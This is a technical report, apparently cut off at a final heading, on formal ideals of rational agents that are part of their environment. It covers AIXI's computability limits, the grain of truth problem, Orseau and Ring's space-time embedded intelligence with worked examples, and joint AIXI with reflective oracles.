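# Competing formal ideals of an agent that is part of its environment

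## What it means for an agent to be part of the world it models

Embedded agency is the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. A person, a robot or a trading program runs on physical parts that the surrounding world supplies and can copy or damage. That world may also contain other reasoners that are just as capable. Most mathematical theories of rational choice leave this out and treat the agent and its environment as separate systems that exchange signals. An agent in such a theory is *dualistic*. An *embedded agent* is made from its environment's materials and computed by its environment, which can interfere with it.

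AIXI, the best-known formal ideal of a rational agent, is dualistic. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. Several later theories propose different ideals for an embedded agent. This report describes AIXI first because most of these theories use its vocabulary and start from its defects.

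### Agents, environments and universes

At each time step, the agent takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and usually a reward between 0 and 1. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is the *history*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each percept, given the history and the action just taken. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected total reward there, usually with later rewards counting for less.

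An environment in this sense takes the agent's actions as input. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use the word *universe* for a hypothesis that generates the actions and the percepts together. Pairing a policy with an environment always yields a universe. Using universes as hypotheses gives an agent beliefs about where its own actions come from, the one thing that environments leave out.

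### Learning by weighing hypotheses

An agent that does not know its environment can hold several hypotheses and give each a weight. Suppose a box has a button and a lamp. Under hypothesis A, each press lights the lamp with probability 0.8, and under hypothesis B, with probability 0.4. The agent starts with weight 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B. Its probability that the first press lights the lamp is the weighted average, 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5.

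Say the lamp lights. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to this result, which makes 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, and then rescales the two so that they sum to 1. The new weights are 0.4 and 0.6. A run in which A is true might go like this:

| Results so far | Weight on A | Weight on B | Predicted chance of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
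| light | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| light, light | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| light, light, dark | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 10 presses, 8 lights | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 20 presses, 16 lights | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.80 |

A quarter of this mixture is hypothesis A, so the mixture gives any sequence of results at least a quarter of the probability that A gives it. A predictor *dominates* a hypothesis if it always gives the data at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives. The fraction may be tiny, but it may not shrink as the data grow. Because the mixture dominates A, its total prediction error on the usual logarithmic measure can exceed A's by at most two bits (the base-2 logarithm of 4), however many times the agent presses the button.

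That cap holds whether or not A is true. When the mixture dominates the true environment, a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 gives a much stronger result. With probability one, the mixture's predictions of the entire future converge to the correct ones. Meulemans and colleagues stress that the theorem holds even if the environment changes over time, so the environment may contain other agents that are also learning. But the theorem covers only the sequence of actions the agent actually takes, so the mixture may stay wrong forever about what an untried action would have done.

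The convergence can fail badly if no hypothesis in the class is true. Suppose the lamp lights on about 61 per cent of presses. The evidence for A and the evidence for B then balance on average, so the weights keep wandering between near-certainty in A and near-certainty in B. The agent's forecasts swing between 0.8 and 0.4, when a steady 0.61 would have been right.

A *universal mixture* applies the same device to roughly every hypothesis that a program can generate. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in the 1960s. A hypothesis whose shortest program is *n* bits long gets weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight and none starts with zero. The mixture dominates every hypothesis in the class, which means that its total loss exceeds that of a 100-bit hypothesis by at most about 100 bits, however long it keeps predicting.

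### AIXI's decision rule

AIXI plans with a universal mixture of environments. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the obstacles to a theory of embedded agents, give its rule for the action at step *k* as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

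The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *U* is a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program; *q* is a program and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. For one possible sequence of actions *a*, observations *o* and rewards *r*, the last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would output exactly those observations and rewards (the percepts) given those actions. This sum excludes programs that contradict the history, so the formula needs no separate step for learning. The bracket holds the total reward from now until the last step that counts, *m*. Further left, each Σ averages over the percepts that might arrive at a step, and each max picks the best action at that step given everything the agent would have seen by then. The arg max at the far left returns the action itself.

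Two features of the rule come up repeatedly in later theories. First, the rule maximizes over AIXI's future actions, so AIXI treats them as a plan it will carry out rather than as events to predict. Second, the actions are inputs to *U*, and no program *q* computes them.

AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward on average over all the environments in the class, weighted by simplicity. *From AGI to ASI* takes this as an upper bound on machine intelligence, while Demski and Garrabrant call the result fairly trivial because it nearly restates the definition. It does not guarantee that AIXI eventually acts well in every environment, and with some initial weights AIXI does not.

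### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

A quantity is *computable* if some program can calculate it to any desired accuracy. It is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approach it from below, with no guarantee of how close it is at any point. The chance that a randomly chosen program halts is lower semicomputable, because the tally of programs that have halted can only rise as more programs are run for longer. A quantity is *limit computable* if a program's estimates of it may move up and down but eventually settle, with no sign of when they have. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare this to an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any point and whose current answer will be good if it has run long enough.

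The environments in AIXI's class and their universal mixture are all lower semicomputable, but AIXI is not. Leike and Hutter first prove by contradiction that no program computes it. If a program did, there would be a computable environment that runs this program alongside the agent, gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives reward 1 at every step after the first deviation. Because this environment is computable, it would have some positive weight in the mixture, say one in a thousand. In this environment, AIXI receives 0 at every step and learns to expect 0, until at some point it expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward from continuing. But the environment has predicted every reward correctly, so its weight is still at least one in a thousand. Since deviating would earn the maximum from then on in this environment, AIXI expects at least a thousandth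 of the maximum from deviating. It therefore deviates from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

A policy that always picks one definite action from a finite list is lower semicomputable exactly when it is computable, so the proof shows that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. By default, AIXI is not even limit computable, for two reasons. Its rule for choosing actions has to detect exact ties, and the usual definition of value over an unlimited future counts only rewards in histories that never end, while some programs in the class stop producing output. Leike and Hutter fix both problems by counting every reward and accepting an agent whose value is within a small margin of the best. This version is limit computable but still lies outside the class of environments it considers.

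AIXI's hypotheses thus do not include AIXI itself, for two separate reasons. Each hypothesis describes only the environment and leaves out the agent, and none is computationally powerful enough to contain AIXI. Switching to hypotheses about whole universes, which include the agent, solves only the first problem.

The harm this does is less clear than people often suppose. AIXI's mixture still predicts nearly as well as any computable predictor, whatever the world is like, so the bound on its prediction error still holds. But the known guarantees about AIXI's *actions* all assume that the true environment is in the class, so they no longer apply. Nobody has proven whether AIXI would act well or badly among equally powerful agents.

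### The grain of truth

The condition that fails here is called a *grain of truth*. An agent meets it if its hypothesis class contains the true world, including the agent itself and any other agents in it. The term comes from game theory, where Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied the condition in 1993. In infinitely repeated games, players who each have a grain of truth about the others and respond optimally to their beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing only their own policy.

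Small classes can meet the condition. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains the policies that cooperate until a fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. It also contains the policy that defects only after the other player does. A player who is unsure which of these policies the opponent is using does best to cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect. That response is also in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is added to the class, the best response changes and is no longer in the class.

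Adding the missing response to the class does not help. It gives the other player something new to be uncertain about, which changes that player's best response, which must then be added too, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues instead want a fixed point, a class rich enough to contain the optimal agents defined over it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that any Nash equilibrium supplies a trivial fixed point if each player's class contains only the equilibrium policies, but such players have nothing left to learn. The hard problem is to find a large class that is also a fixed point.

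A lone learner in a passive world can assume without contradiction that its hypothesis class contains the true environment, though the assumption may be false. When agents predict each other, the same assumption can be inconsistent. For example, if two players of rock-paper-scissors each foresaw the other's move and played to beat it, both would win, which is impossible.

### The separate demands

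Demski and Garrabrant list four complications for embedded agents: they lack clear input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. They warn against treating these complications as separate. An agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, making it unclear which outputs are its own. They sort the open problems into decision theory, world-models, building trustworthy successors, and preventing conflict between an agent's own subsystems. A slightly different division is more convenient for comparing ideals.

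An embedded agent is smaller than the world. It cannot store a full model of a world that includes its own storage, even if its capacity grows. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* builds this limit into its formal setting. An embedded agent also cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs. It might know the exact laws of physics and still be unsure what they imply for tomorrow. Bayesian theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that an agent knows every consequence of each hypothesis, and the agent needs that knowledge to calculate how well the hypothesis predicted the data.

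*Other parts of the world can inspect and change the agent.* Other agents may inspect its code, and events may alter its memory or its policy. The agent may also rewrite itself, and then it needs reasons to trust a successor whose choices it cannot foresee. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI's policy as fixed, so nothing in the environment can overwrite it. This leads to the common worry that AIXI could not understand an anvil falling on its own hardware.

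*Its world contains reasoners as strong as it is.* This is the demand that the grain of truth makes exact.

Finally, the agent must *find itself in the world*. It has to work out which part of the world makes its decisions, which is harder if there are several copies of it, and then ask what would happen if that part did something else. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and its expected reward given that it takes the five is zero divided by zero. An agent that relies on proofs can do worse. Löb's theorem implies that a certain simple agent of this type can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The proven statement is then true, but only because the agent never takes the ten.

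A theory can meet some of these demands and not others, and praise for a theory often depends on which demands the writer has in mind. *From AGI to ASI* says that the framework of Meulemans and colleagues has addressed AIXI's inability to see itself as embedded. The framework does supply a grain of truth, but Meulemans and colleagues state that their list of requirements omits the case in which the agent or the environment modifies the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter likewise think well of an earlier variant of AIXI that has a grain of truth, but say its serious limitation is that it assumes unbounded computation.

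### What an ideal is for

A formal ideal such as AIXI defines perfect performance, so that one can measure real systems against it and ask whether they are getting closer. Nobody expects to run AIXI itself, but programs that approximate it exist. The better ones are guaranteed to improve with more computing time, but they need so much of it that they remain mostly of theoretical interest. Leike and Hutter even require that any ideal of a perfect agent be limit computable, because an ordinary machine cannot approach anything harder to compute.

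People disagree about whether real reasoners "approximate" such ideals at all. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an online instalment of Demski and Garrabrant's survey, argued that these ideals usually amount to searching through all practical strategies and following the best, which is not itself a practical strategy. A strong chess player will often make the same moves as someone who consults every chess player in existence and weighs the advice by past results, but the player is not doing a smaller version of that. Another commenter replied that minimax, the exhaustive search of a game's possible continuations, can't be completed for chess, yet cutting it off after a few moves and scoring the positions by rule of thumb makes a decent chess program. The first commenter answered that many different series converge to π, and that knowing the value of π does not tell you which of them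 is accurate after ten terms.

Both views have a point, because an ideal can be the limit of how better and better reasoners behave without being a guide to building such a reasoner. Only the weaker sense, the limit of behaviour, matters here. The *embedded limit* is the single ideal, if there is one, that ever more capable reasoners inside the world would approach in their behaviour.

AIXI is a reasonable candidate for the limit if one reasoner grows while the rest of the world stays the same. If the reasoner's rivals, copies and successors grow too, together they approach a world that AIXI's hypotheses leave out. There may also be no single limit. Reasoners could improve without end and still differ because they started with different priors or made different choices about how to deal with their copies.

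Four families of theory offer alternatives to AIXI. Space-time embedded intelligence, which Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed in 2012, defines the ideal agent as the best program that a designer could place in the world. A line of AIXI variants keeps the universal mixture but uses reflective oracles to enlarge the hypotheses until they can contain the agent, and has the agent predict its own actions. Logical induction, from Scott Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, describes a computable reasoner, which is therefore always still working out what its beliefs imply. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism gives the agent beliefs about which computations the world is running, including its own, and judges each option by its worst case over a set of probability distributions.

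## The view that the ideal is the best program to place in the world: space-time embedded intelligence

AIXI's decision rule picks an action at every step. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring instead sought the best program to put into the world at the start, given that the world will run it and may rewrite it. They built this definition from two earlier ones, a measure of intelligence that ignores the computing resources an agent uses and a standard of rationality that accounts for them.

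### Scoring programs instead of actions

Shane Legg, working with Hutter, had turned AIXI into a measure that gives every policy π a score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here ν ranges over computable environments in which total reward never exceeds 1, *K*(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and *V* is the expected total reward that π earns in ν. The measure is the simplicity-weighted average that AIXI maximizes, so AIXI has the highest score. But it ignores how long a policy takes to compute, and Orseau and Ring point out that a real machine built to AIXI's specification would compute forever without acting.

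A standard that takes computing time into account already existed. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, started from a particular machine *M*, which runs the agent's program for a limited number of instructions per time step. If the program has not reached a decision by then, the machine does nothing or repeats its last action. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

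$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

where 𝓛 is the set of programs that *M* can run and *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M* in a set **E** of environments. In chess, no program on an ordinary computer always finds the best move before its time runs out, so perfect play is a standard that no designer can meet. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (2 to the power of about 67 million), and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules.

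The best program need not be the one that aims for the best decision. Russell and Subramanian consider three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A program that runs only the slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it averages 0.21. A program that runs the procedures from fastest to slowest, and acts on the best result it has at the deadline, averages 0.25. In their simulation of a mail-sorting machine, where letters arrive at unpredictable moments, the best sequence of recognition networks beat the best single network by about 7 per cent at six letters a minute, with no extra computing power.

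They also define a looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, its worst-case performance would be at least as good as any rival's on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. This ignores constant factors in speed, as the usual analysis of algorithms does.

Orseau and Ring combine the two approaches. They keep Legg's wide range of environments, but consider only programs that use at most *t̃* computing steps per interaction and *l̃* bits for code and memory together. At each step, the current program receives only the latest observation and outputs an action and the program that will run next, so any memory of earlier events has to be in the code it passes on. The best agent is the starting program with the highest expected utility. No algorithm can find this program in general, but it is an ordinary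 program that stays within the limits.

### Moving the agent into the world

So far only the agent can rewrite its own code. A *space-embedded* agent keeps its code and memory in the world, where other things can change them. At each step it proposes a next program, and the world returns the one that will run, which may be a damaged version of the proposal or an unrelated program. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the world can read and write them directly in its code. Such an agent could predict that its programmers will give it new sensors or faster code, which AIXI cannot do even in principle. But a device outside the world still computes the agent, instantly and without using any of the world's resources.

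A *space-time-embedded* agent has no such device. The world's own dynamics run its code, so the definition no longer needs the time limit *t̃*: the agent gets whatever computation the world provides. Its proposal and the world's response now come from the same process, and Orseau and Ring fold them into one step. What remains is a sequence of programs π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, and this definition:

$$\pi^*:=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

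$$V(\pi_{<t}):=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr]$$

ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) is the probability that the world produces program π_t at step *t*, given the programs before it. The utility function *u* scores the sequence up to that step, and γ_t is the weight of the step. The value of a sequence is the expected utility of the next step plus the expected value of everything after it. ρ takes no actions as input, so it is a universe rather than an environment. This rule maximizes only over the first program, whereas AIXI's rule maximizes at every future step.

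That first program can be at most *l̃* bits long. Without the limit there might be no best program, since a longer one could always store more prepared answers. Orseau and Ring interpret *l̃* as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only at the start, because the world determines the agent's size after the first step. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a finite world would make even this limit unnecessary.

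Later members of the sequence need not be programs in the ordinary sense. Orseau and Ring describe π_t as a window onto the part of the world that the utility function evaluates, and this window can cover the entire world.

### A world with four programs

Suppose the first program has only two bits. The first bit is the agent's heart, the second is a guard, and utility is 1 for each step on which the heart is 1. At each step a projectile arrives with probability ½. It sets the guard to 0 if the guard is 1, and otherwise sets the heart to 0. If no projectile arrives and the guard is 1, the world sets the heart to 1. Nothing else ever changes. The expected total utility of each starting program is then as follows:

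| First program (heart, guard) | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Unlimited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 01 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.375 | 2 |
| 11 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 3 |

For example, 01 becomes 11 with probability ½ and 00 otherwise. Becoming 11 earns 1 at once and an expected 1.75 over the next two steps, so the three-step value of 01 is ½ × (1 + 1.75) = 1.375.

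The best program is 11. Over two or more steps, 01 beats 10, even though 10 starts with a heart and 01 doesn't. A program's value depends only on what the world goes on to do with its bits. Neither bit represents the utility function, and no program here makes a plan.

Orseau and Ring's own example works the same way on a larger scale. The world is a *cellular automaton* such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and all change by the same local rule. The first program is the starting state of a square block of cells, and the cells around it may be in any state. Utility is 1 as long as a particular pattern in the block, the heart, survives, even if it drifts away from its original cells. Small travelling patterns called *gliders* can come in from outside and destroy it. The best block is the one whose heart lasts the most steps on average, and a large enough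 block might achieve this by learning about its surroundings and avoiding the gliders.

### What the definition gets right

The definition accounts for all the effects of embeddedness through ρ, including the possibility that the agent runs out of memory, suffers damage or dies. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a game that Legg's measure fails to capture. A box contains ten prizes. An agent can take one, or it can crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long computation. The box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent. The result depends on how the agent computes its action as well as on the action, so an environment that receives only actions cannot represent the game. The space-time-embedded definition can, because it treats the heat as another effect of running the agent's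 program.

Self-reference needs no special treatment either. When an embedded agent calculates the consequences of its actions, the calculation itself changes the world, and an accurate prediction would have to allow for that. Orseau and Ring give the agent no method for doing so. They rank the starting programs by how well each turns out, so the best program handles self-reference to whatever extent improves its results in its world. The ranking also avoids the puzzle of the five- and ten-dollar bills, because a designer can compare a program that takes the five with one that takes the ten without either program having to reason about an action it is certain not to take.

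### The designer's position

This advantage comes with a drawback, which Orseau and Ring acknowledge. Once the program is running, its choices result from the world's computation, and only whatever process wrote the first program genuinely chooses. *Embedded World-Models* objects that the definition relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it, while embedded agents cannot step outside their universe.

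One reply is that a standard for judging programs need not be a procedure the program could follow. Bounded optimality has the same structure, because Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent, a statement of the designer's problem. People who build AI systems do choose starting programs, and Orseau and Ring present their equation as a precise statement of what those people are trying to achieve.

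The reply is partly right, but the designer is also part of the world. Orseau and Ring note that the world's initial conditions ultimately produce the programmers and therefore the program. If ρ includes the designer, the designer must ask what would follow from writing programs they will never write, which is the problem of the two bills again. If ρ is a mixture over whole histories, conditioning on a first program also shifts weight towards worlds in which someone would write that program, so a program could look good merely because writing it would be good news about the world. The definition moves the difficulty of self-reference from the agent to the designer, where it is harmless only if the designer can treat the choice of program as a free input.

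### The missing world model

A small change to the two-bit example shows that the best program depends on ρ. Suppose the designer also considers a second world possible, where any program with its guard up turns into 00 at the next step and all other programs stay as they are. In that world, 10 earns 3 over three steps and the others earn nothing. If the designer gives the second world more than about 31 per cent probability, the best program changes from 11 to 10.

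The definition does not specify that probability. Orseau and Ring concede that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", by which they mean the universe we live in. Hibbard admires the framework for being general enough to express any way of embedding an agent, but objects that it has no formula for calculating ρ from observations. Soares concludes that the framework sheds little light on *naturalized induction*, the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains and computes it, because whoever applies the definition must supply the beliefs in advance. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, make the same point about any plan to score agents by the utility they would produce in reality. Such a plan is incomplete until someone specifies which worlds are possible, how likely each one is, and how to score an agent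 within it. Orseau and Ring specify only how to score an agent, and only for someone who already has a utility function.

A defender can reply that this view can use AIXI's solution too. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture for ρ, adjusted for whatever people know about the real world. Leuenberger (2014) develops a version of this idea in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*. He identifies the agent's program with the complete state of a mind at one moment, and supposes that a universal computer running a random program writes out the sequence of such states. The agent knows its present state *a* but not where *a* comes in the sequence. Leuenberger derives that the agent should weight the utility of any other state *b* by 2 to the power −*K*(*b*|*a*), up to a constant factor, where *K*(*b*|*a*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *b* from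 *a*.

This shows that a definite formula can fill the gap, but the formula also settles questions the designer did not ask. Under it, an agent cares about other minds according to how easily a program could compute them from the agent's own mind, whether or not they are the agent's future. Most random programs also output strings that have nothing to do with minds. Leuenberger sets these aside because their utility is probably tiny and hard for an agent to influence. He leaves open how an agent can influence a sequence that a program has already fixed, and compares this to the puzzle of free will.

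### Worlds that single out one agent

Even with ρ settled, some guarantees are impossible. Orseau and Ring observe that once the world contains the agent's code, no agent that learns from rewards is asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that detects its code and gives it reward 0 at every step, but gives all other agents reward 1. Learning can't help the agent, because the reward depends on its code rather than its actions. A dualistic environment can't do this because it receives only actions, so two programs that act alike get the same rewards.

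Suppose there are four two-bit programs and four worlds, where each world gives no reward to a different program and full reward to the other three. If the worlds are equally likely, all four programs have the same expected reward, so they can be ranked only if some worlds are more likely than others.

π* is still well defined, because the definition requires only the best average under ρ. But nobody can defend π* by proving that it eventually does as well as any rival in every possible world. A preference for simple worlds reduces this problem. A world that singles out a long and intricate program must contain a description of that program, so it gets little weight in a universal mixture, although this protects very short programs less.

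### Whether the definition assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter grant that space-time embedding seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions. Their objection has merit, since Orseau and Ring derive almost nothing about how the best program would behave, and the two-bit example shows that changing ρ can change which program is best.

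Defenders could answer that bounded optimality looks just as empty until someone specifies a machine and a class of environments. Russell and Subramanian specified both and could then prove which programs are best. For instance, when the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. Space-time embedding would similarly need someone to specify how a world works and prove something about the agents inside it.

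*The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, which Alex Lewandowski and colleagues published in December 2025, adopts part of this view. Their world is *universal-local*, meaning that its dynamics can simulate any algorithm and every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. One example is the Game of Life, where each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in this world is an *embedded automaton* with three finite regions of cells, for input, output and internal state. One function computes the output from the input and internal state, and another computes the next internal state from the same two. The world's own rule carries out both functions.

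Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the dualistic picture correctly describes part of such a world if the input region contains everything outside the agent that can affect its internal state over a certain number of the world's steps. The automaton is then equivalent to an ordinary policy with memory, acting in a partially observed environment. Anything that crosses the boundary counts as input, even a glider that wrecks the internal state. But the regions are fixed sets of cells, so the result does not cover an agent that moves or merges into its surroundings, as Orseau and Ring's heart agent might.

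They also prove that every such agent has a finite capacity, however large, and that some patterns of input and output are therefore impossible for it. These limits follow from the agent being inside the world, whereas Russell and Subramanian had to stipulate the limits of their machine. The agent also occupies many cells, and one step of its computation may take many steps of the world, so it generally cannot observe the world's changes in full detail or as fast as they happen.

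To study learning under these limits, Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal called *interactivity*. It is the complexity of the agent's future inputs and outputs, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces them, minus their complexity given the agent's past. An agent scores well if its future is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that the highest achievable interactivity depends on the agent's capacity, and that an agent that stops learning falls short of it. Their proof of the upper bound assumes that the agent generates the whole stream of inputs and outputs, although a rich world could supply patterns that no small agent could generate. The bound is therefore most secure when the agent observes only its own actions.

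In that setting, their experiment trained policy networks to produce actions that a simple predictor could learn to predict but would get wrong without further learning. Deep linear networks kept producing such actions, and did better with more layers. Networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity failed to keep doing so, and their actions had no predictable structure.

However, the result that an agent must never stop learning depends on the choice of goal. Lewandowski and colleagues call it speculative that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting. If utility counts only the steps that a heart survives, the best program may be one that never learns, like 11 in the two-bit world.

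## The view that AIXI needs hypotheses that can contain it: reflective oracles

Orseau and Ring do not specify how likely each possible world is. AIXI's universal mixture assigns these probabilities, but its hypotheses leave out the agent. A second family of theories keeps the mixture and enlarges the hypotheses. The most direct way is for the mixture to predict the agent's actions along with its percepts, so that each hypothesis describes a universe containing the agent instead of only the agent's environment.

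### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff's mixture ξ to the whole history and plans with this probability for the next percept:

$$\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t),\qquad w_i(h\,a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

Here *h* is the history, *a*_t is the action under consideration, *e*_t is the next percept, and each ν_i is a universe with initial weight *w*_i. The updated weights depend on *a*_t, so a universe gains weight if it gave the action a high probability. Suppose two universes are equally likely. In the first, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9, and a press lights a lamp with probability 0.8. In the second, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. AIXI takes the press as an input and expects light with probability 0.6. Joint AIXI treats the press as evidence for the first universe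 and expects light with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by what one should expect on learning that the agent takes it.

Researchers usually assumed that joint AIXI fails, but nobody had proved it. They had reason to doubt it because no universe in the mixture generates the agent's actions, so the usual learning guarantees do not apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their test world, each action is 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the last action. They prove that for some sequence of actions, the total probability that the mixture gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. Under AIXI's own mixture, this probability does not shrink to zero, because that mixture dominates the test world.

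The proof adapts a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. As Kusum (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, the adversary uses the mixture's own forecasts to choose each free bit, then repeats it as the next bit.

The mixture fails only because, infinitely often, it assigns a substantial probability to the history ending. Some of its programs stop producing output, so its probabilities for the possible next percepts can sum to less than 1. *Normalizing* the mixture means dividing each of these probabilities by their sum. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized mixture learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions are. Normalizing doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two percepts, so even in the original mixture, the probability of the wrong percept must become negligible relative to that of the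 right one.

No one knows whether normalizing also works for worlds that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that defeat it. In the copying world, an agent that always picks 1 earns the maximum reward, and even the original mixture learns to predict that sequence because a short program generates it. The harmful sequences are all uncomputable, but this does not rule them out, because there is no reason to expect joint AIXI's policy to be computable.

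### How a reflective oracle works

Normalizing improves the predictions but does not bring joint AIXI's actions into its hypothesis class. That requires hypotheses with more computing power, and the obvious ways of adding it fail. A *halting oracle* is an imaginary device that reports whether an ordinary program ever stops. A program with one could carry out Solomonoff induction. But Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that the device covers only programs that do not use it. If the hypotheses can use it too, the predictor again needs something stronger. Kusum notes that the same problem arises with any oracle whose answers are deterministic.

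Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, close the gap with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A query consists of a program *M* and a rational number *p* between 0 and 1. The program may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. The query asks whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than *p*. For a program that always halts and outputs 0 or 1, a *reflective* oracle must satisfy two conditions:

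$$P(M^O=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;P(O(M,p)=1)=1$$

$$P(M^O=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;P(O(M,p)=0)=1$$

The superscript means that *M* runs with access to the oracle *O*. If the probability is exactly *p*, neither condition applies, and the oracle may answer 0 or 1 with any probabilities. Every call is an independent draw, even when a query is repeated.

The difficult case is a program that asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite:

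$$M^O=1-O(M,\tfrac12)$$

Let *x* be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this query. The program then outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*. If *x* were less than ½, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the first condition would require *x* = 1, a contradiction. If *x* were greater than ½, the program would output 1 less than half the time, so the second condition would require *x* = 0, again a contradiction. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip, which is consistent because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may answer at random.

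The threshold need not be one half. If the program asks about 0.7 and outputs the opposite of the answer, the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.3, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.7. As the oracle's probability of answering 1 rises from 0 to 1, the program's probability of outputting 1 falls continuously from 1 to 0, so at some point it equals the threshold, where any answer is permissible. A deterministic oracle can only answer 1 with probability 0 or 1, and both are inconsistent. Fallenstein and colleagues extend this idea to all programs and all queries at once, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the kind of result also used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

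The oracle also handles programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses a stricter definition, under which the oracle must answer as if the program outputs 1 with some probability *q* between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Another program can determine *q* to any desired precision by querying the oracle with a series of thresholds. Every oracle program therefore defines a proper probability distribution, without the missing probability that misleads joint AIXI.

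### A predictor that belongs to its own class

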